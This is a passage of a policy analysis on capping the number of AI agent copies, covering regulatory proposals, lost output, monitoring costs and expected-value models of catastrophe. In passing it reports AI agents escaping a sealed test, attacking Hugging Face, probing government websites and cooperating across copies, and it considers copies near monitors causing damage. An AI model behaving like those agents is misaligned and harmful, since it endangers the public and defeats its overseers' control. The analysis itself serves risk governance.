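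Developers could run even more copies within the speed limit by "distilling" a large model, which means training a smaller one to imitate it. Aguirre's rules count the large model's training towards the small one's total, which closes one loophole, but the speed limit stays the same. Developers could therefore run ten times as many copies of a model with a tenth of the active parameters.

New training methods also make the models on small clusters more capable. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep up, governments would have to cut the largest permitted unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. The draft therefore also bans research that makes AI training more efficient, though Scher and colleagues say such a ban is normally a bad idea.

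A limit on the number of copies stays the same when each copy needs less computation, but it allows more total work as each copy becomes more capable every year. A regulator could combine copy and computation limits by setting the limit in copies and measuring how much computation each new model needs per copy, perhaps with a test like Artificial Analysis's. This would give each model its own ceiling in operations, which chip meters could enforce. The regulator would then lower the number of permitted copies whenever a new model turned out to be more dangerous.

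The conversions in this table use 20 copies per H100, except where it gives another basis.

| Proposal | What it limits | What it implies for copies | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nothing directly; training computation and user numbers trigger duties | No ceiling | European Commission |
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Computation used to develop a system | No ceiling on copies of existing models | Countries that sign the treaty |
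| Aguirre | Speed of a connected system, 10²⁰ operations a second | About 2 million connected copies; isolated ones may not count | Chipmakers and national regulators, later an international agency |
| Scher and colleagues | Unmonitored clusters, 16 H100s | About 320 per cluster; no ceiling in declared facilities | A coalition led by the US and China, with inspectors |
| AI Futures Project, minimum share | Computing power not used for customers, 30% | At least 700,000 customers' copies for every million the chips could run | Auditors inside companies |
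| AI Futures Project, nine-month rule | Age of models used for AI research | No research copies of the newest model; no ceiling on customers' copies | Auditors inside companies |
| AI Futures Project, risk limit | Estimated existential risk, for example 1% a month | About 1,200 if p is 1 in 10,000 a year and every failure is catastrophic | Independent assessors and the US government |
| Plan A | Computing power, 5 billion H100s for the US in 2032 | About 100 billion | National regulators, with the US and China checking each other |

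## What keeping deployment small costs

Limiting the number of copies means losing the work that more copies would have done. The loss is large when each copy does a separate job, since ten thousand copies can serve about ten thousand times as many customers as one. It is smaller when copies work together on a single hard problem, because they interfere with each other's work.

### How much an extra copy adds

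International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem about the Euler equations. OpenAI then put 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and they had a proof after 88 hours. Another AI model spent 17 hours rewriting the proof so that a computer could check it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treats the problem as solved, although no outside mathematicians had verified the proof when OpenAI announced it.

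The 88 hours come to 880,000 copy-hours, or about a century of work for one copy. OpenAI says the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages on this problem. On average, each agent wrote 41 tokens a second and sent a message every 20 minutes.

According to Understanding AI, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that 1,000 agents might have done the job nearly as well as 10,000, but that the company hadn't checked because running thousands of agents is so expensive. He attributed less than 10% of the success to the agents working together and most of it to the model.

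Economists describe this kind of teamwork with an exponent, λ. A team of N copies works N^λ times as fast as one copy, so λ is 1 if the work divides perfectly and lower if the copies duplicate effort or wait for each other. Toby Ord, whose estimate Understanding AI reports, puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, about the same as for human teams. OpenAI used a different model for Navier–Stokes, but if the same exponents applied, smaller teams would have needed these times:

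| Agents | Time if λ = 0.7 | Copy-hours | Time if λ = 0.5 | Copy-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.7 days | 880,000 | 3.7 days | 880,000 |
| 1,000 | 18 days | 441,000 | 12 days | 278,000 |
| 100 | 92 days | 221,000 | 37 days | 88,000 |

With 1,000 agents, the proof would have taken one or two weeks longer and used a third to a half as many copy-hours. This partly answers the earlier objection that a limit only spreads the same total risk over a longer time. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per year, the full team's 100 copy-years carry a 1% risk, and the smaller team's carry 0.3% to 0.5%. The reduction applies only to copies that share a task. Copies on separate jobs don't slow each other down, so limiting their number delays the work without reducing the total copy-hours.

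The table also assumes that a smaller team could finish the work at all. The futurist Ramez Naam thinks it usually could. In an October 2026 review of research on parallel agents, he finds that adding agents solves many problems faster but does little to help solve harder ones. The clearest evidence from larger teams, he finds, shows logarithmic gains or worse. If gains are logarithmic and ten agents score five points more than one agent, then 100 agents would score ten points more than one, and 1,000 would score fifteen more.

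Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 fit this pattern. Understanding AI reports that results improved most when the number of agents rose from 1 to 10. When every team had two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

Naam also points out that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. But experiments need chips too, so the gap may reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of useful work for agents. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* takes the opposite view of AI research as a whole, finding that the returns to research effort are probably high enough for progress to speed itself up, though it lists the number of experiments that fixed hardware can run as a major obstacle.

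Some evidence suggests that teams can do things a single agent can't. Understanding AI describes a September paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams beat single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only a team ever succeeded. Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* reports that on several tasks, groups of limited agents that bid for the right to act beat a more powerful system working alone. A limit that allowed teams of ten or a hundred agents might preserve most of these gains, but nobody has shown this for the hardest problems.

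### Sixteen agents and a flag

Larger teams of agents sometimes do worse than smaller ones. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) gave each agent a small piece of a hidden national flag and had the agents exchange guesses in pairs until they settled on a country. Accuracy peaked at 16 agents. In one game with the French flag, four agents had too little evidence, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru.

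The explanation is mostly which pieces the agents hold. Suppose that 20% of pieces clearly show the right country and 2% clearly suggest a wrong one. With four agents, there is a 41% chance that nobody holds a piece that clearly shows the right country. With 16, that chance falls to 3%, and there is still a 72% chance that nobody holds a misleading piece. With 64, the chance that nobody holds a misleading piece is only 27%. An agent with a misleading piece keeps repeating its wrong guess and persuades others whose own pieces contain little evidence.

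NTT Research's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026) uses this result to advise companies to look for an "optimal operating range", but the paper reporting the result warns against drawing conclusions about deployed groups of agents. The peak at 16 comes from a guessing game played by copies of GPT-4o, an old model, so there is no reason to expect the same number with other models or tasks.

Two of the results matter for safety, one favoring larger groups and the other smaller ones. Small groups more often agreed unanimously on a wrong country, which Pavlova and Tanaka consider more dangerous than a split because no agent is left to correct the mistake. But larger groups were harder to correct. Giving one agent in eight a decisive piece improved accuracy by 40% in a group of eight and by about 17% in a group of 128.

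Teams of agents do especially badly when each step of a job changes what the next step requires. The Decoder reports that Kim and colleagues (2025) found losses of up to 70% on such planning tasks, because agents lose context when they hand work to each other.

A limit on the total number of copies would therefore be most harmful where there are many separate jobs, such as serving customers or checking thousands of programs for faults. It would also slow urgent work that can be split among copies. It would have little effect on step-by-step planning, or on a hard problem with no deadline. Copies doing separate jobs don't need to communicate, so they add least to the danger of copies acting together. Limiting how many copies can communicate on one task would sacrifice much less useful work than limiting the total.

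### Lost sales and output

The Navier–Stokes figures give a rough value for a copy's work. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote across all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. At that price, the Navier–Stokes work alone would cost $6.5 million, consistent with the "millions of dollars" OpenAI executives gave in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The $6.5 million works out to about $7.40 per copy-hour, or $65,000 for a copy that works at this pace all year.

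A company limited to 10,000 copies could then sell at most $650 million worth of output a year. If it had the chips and the customers for a million copies, the limit would cost it about $64 billion a year in sales. The true loss would be smaller, since customers' copies spend much of their time idle. But the work is presumably worth more to customers than its price, and they would lose the difference.

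The best reply, as with the minimum share for customers, is to limit only the newest agent. If the company used its remaining chips for older agents and their output sold for half the price, the loss would fall from $64 billion to $32 billion a year. The company could also auction its permitted copies. A customer who wanted 100 agents for one hard problem would probably drop to ten when the price rose, and would lose little. Even so, $32 billion a year is a lot to give up to protect against a risk nobody has measured.

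### Defenders and safety researchers

The work of finding security holes is easy to divide among copies, so a limit would slow defenders down almost in proportion. Suppose that 50,000 widely used programs need checking and each takes one copy ten hours. Ten thousand copies would finish in about two days, and 1,000 copies would take three weeks. An attacker needs only one of the holes and could run an openly released model, which no developer's limit would cover.

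Naam (2026) argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that broad access is the best way to get strong tools to defenders, and that concentrated power is a greater risk than widespread AI. He says he would change his mind if he believed an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Supporters of a copy limit are mostly concerned about such a model, so they disagree with him more about how dangerous the next models will be than about access.

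A developer can reserve copies for defenders, and defenders may be limited by something other than the number of copies. Anthropic blocks many hacking requests but exempts approved users through its Cyber Verification Program. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, is baffled that Hugging Face apparently tried to respond to the July attack with the ordinary commercial version of Claude and had not applied for the exemption. More copies would not have helped, because the model refuses the work.

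AI agents also do safety research, and a limit could slow that research enough to even increase the total risk. In the earlier example, 100 copies ran for a century while researchers halved the chance of failure every year, and the total risk was about 2%. If the limit left researchers with so little help that the chance fell by only 10% a year, the total risk would be about 9.5%.

A limit on copies could exempt safety research or reserve a fixed share of the copies for it. There is some precedent for this in OpenAI's decision to give priority to safety and alignment work when it moved its research to more secure systems in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If experiments are short of chips, running fewer agents would also free some for them. But exempt copies would work close to the models and monitors they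 study, where a copy that went wrong could do unusual damage.

### Faults that take longer to appear

Running fewer copies means a rare fault takes longer to appear. If a fault shows up once in a million copy-hours, 10,000 copies will run into it after about four days on average, and 100 copies after about 14 months. The developer may replace the model before then. If it does so after six months, 100 copies would have had only a 35% chance of revealing the fault, and the next model might inherit it and be able to do more harm.

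This is a good argument for large deployments of weak agents, whose failures people can survive, but not for agents that could do something irreversible, because the harm would already be done by the time the fault was discovered. The larger fleet also needs just as many copy-hours to find the fault, and it has a hundred times as many copies running when the fault appears. A developer could instead run 10,000 copies in a sealed test for a week, which would give an 81% chance of seeing the fault. That only works if the seal holds, and the seal failed in July.

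### Idle chips and sudden expansion

A version of Karnofsky's worry about unused hardware applies even if the agent never escapes. If a company has chips for a million copies but is allowed to run only 10,000, a court ruling, a new government or an emergency could lead it to run a hundred times as many within an afternoon, when nobody has any experience of the agent at that scale.

Chips left spare by a small deployment probably wouldn't sit idle, because companies would use them for training or for older models. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, yet capacity is still scarce. Using the chips this way would avoid waste, but the deployment could still expand suddenly, since a chip that runs an old model can soon run a new one.

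A rule on how fast the limit can be raised would help more. If the number of copies could at most double each month, growing from 10,000 to a million would take nearly seven months. But a government that wanted the copies badly enough could repeal this rule along with the limit.

How well the new copies would work together is less certain. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* doubts that developers could combine a million separately trained copies into one model that kept all their skills. But copies can cooperate without merging, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed.

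### Rivals who do not limit

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes OpenAI slowing down in August while a competitor sped up. If only one company limits its copies, it loses customers to its rivals and may also fall behind in research.

With Ord's exponents, a rival running ten times as many agents on the same research would progress only three to five times as fast. If that advantage lasted, it would still produce a very large lead. The exponent may also rise as companies get better at training agents to cooperate, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts should account for this kind of improvement. If Forethought is right that AI research can speed itself up, even a small lead could grow.

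Only a limit that also covers rivals would fully address this problem, and governments would find such a limit hard to verify, as described in the previous section. A company acting alone could reduce the damage by setting a tighter limit on copies that serve customers than on copies that do research. But if the AI Futures Project is right that the main danger is inside the companies, the company would be restricting the wrong copies.

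### What companies have held back so far

AI companies accepted some of these drawbacks in 2026, mostly by limiting users, functions or training. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected customers first. Restrictions like these still let each approved customer run many copies. Astra's restriction was also brief, since the model had a public price by the time of the Navier–Stokes announcement.

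Anthropic limited what Claude Opus 5 can do by deliberately not training it on hacking tasks. thezvi writes that its safety filters could therefore trigger 85% less often than those of the more capable Fable 5. This made the product more useful to ordinary customers. He expects the approach to help only for a while, because later models will probably become good at hacking without special training.

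OpenAI's August pause mainly limited training. Help Net Security reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It had also stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters on any work that could execute code or reach the internet. No copies could run on those jobs, just as no copies could run of the experimental models it had shut down in July. OpenAI reviewed each job before letting it resume, and many Astra jobs were still waiting in mid-August.

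OpenAI acknowledged substantial engineering work and "significant costs and delays" to its research, but gave no total cost. Heath (2026) adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources to safety.

The only published estimate is that monitoring adds 20% to the computation of the models it covers. On a fixed stock of chips, a company that could run a million unmonitored copies could run about 833,000 monitored ones. The monitor would have to stop 88% of failures to reduce their number as much as a cut to 100,000 copies would, but the company would get more than eight times as much work done as with 100,000 copies. If a monitor can stop that many failures, it is a much better option than the limit, though this comparison would not hold if the copies shared a fault that the monitor could not detect.

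In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Neither pause seems to have reduced the company's own reliance on agents for long, since its researchers' use of them rose sharply in October.

### The best number of copies

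Setting the value of the work against the risk gives a best number of copies, but the answer depends heavily on what a catastrophe does to the benefits. Let v be the value of one copy's work for a year and L the loss from a catastrophe. If the benefits survive the catastrophe, the expected value of running N copies is:

Value = N × v − L × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

With p at 1 in 10,000 and L at 40,000v, the results are:

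| Copies | Value of the work | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100v | 398v | −298v |
| 1,000 | 1,000v | 3,807v | −2,807v |
| 10,000 | 10,000v | 25,286v | −15,286v |
| 100,000 | 100,000v | 39,998v | 60,002v |

The net value falls until there are about 13,900 copies and then rises. Early copies add a lot of risk, but once a catastrophe is almost certain, further copies add work and hardly any more risk. The best number is therefore always zero or the maximum. A company that could run 100,000 copies but ran only 10,000 as a precaution would turn a large gain into a loss.

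This strange result comes from assuming that a second catastrophe would add no damage. If each failed copy did separate damage of L, the expected loss would be N × p × L, and a copy would be worth running only if v were greater than p × L, however many others were running. In this example p × L is 4v, so the best number of copies would be zero.

If a catastrophe also destroys the benefits, the company gets the value of the work only when every copy gets through the year:

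Value = (1 − p)^N × N × v − L × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

One more copy adds work worth v, but it also adds a chance p of losing everything, which is the value of all the work plus L. The best number is where the two are equal:

v = p × (N × v + L), so N = 1/p − L/v

With p at 1 in 10,000 and L at 4,000v, the best number of copies is 10,000 − 4,000, or 6,000. An intermediate limit is best in this case, but it isn't safe, because 6,000 copies have a 45% chance of causing the catastrophe within a year.

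The formula allows so much risk because L is small. At $65,000 per copy, 4,000v is $260 million, the cost of a bad corporate accident. The calculation suits a company like Cruise, where one accident cost money and ended the service. Once L reaches 10,000v, or $650 million, the best number of copies is zero. The best number is 100, with a risk of 1%, only if L is 9,900v, and the whole programme is then worth about half of one copy's output. So when every copy adds the same value, the formula rarely gives a best number that is small but above zero.

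If returns diminish, so that N copies produce N^λ times as much as the first one, with λ below 1, giving up most of the copies loses much less value. The next table keeps p at 1 in 10,000 and sets L at 500 times the yearly value of the first copy.

| Returns to more copies | Best number if the benefits survive | Best number if they do not | Yearly risk in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 (separate jobs) | As many as possible | 9,500 | 61% |
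| λ = 0.7 | As many as possible | About 2,100 | 19% |
| λ = 0.5 | About 100 | About 96 | 1% |

If the benefits wouldn't survive a catastrophe, the best number of copies differs by a factor of more than 20 between the two ends of Ord's range, so his estimate is too rough to set a limit with. If the benefits would survive and λ is 0.5, running 100 copies is best only for a company that can't run more than about 255,000. Above that number, a catastrophe is already almost certain, and the extra work the copies do outweighs it.

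The analysis so far treats the copies as separate risks. The case for a limit is much stronger if copies can act together once there are enough of them. In the earlier example, 1,000 copies were enough to act together and had a 5% chance per year of doing so, and each copy also had a 1 in a million chance of failing alone. If the company could run up to 10,000 copies and the benefits survive, 999 is the best number whenever L is between about 154,000v and a million v, or roughly $10 billion to $65 billion at $65,000 per copy. Below that range the company should run all 10,000, and above it none. The range is wide enough that a regulator would not need to know L precisely, but it would need to know the threshold, because a limit of 999 would not prevent joint action if 500 copies were enough.
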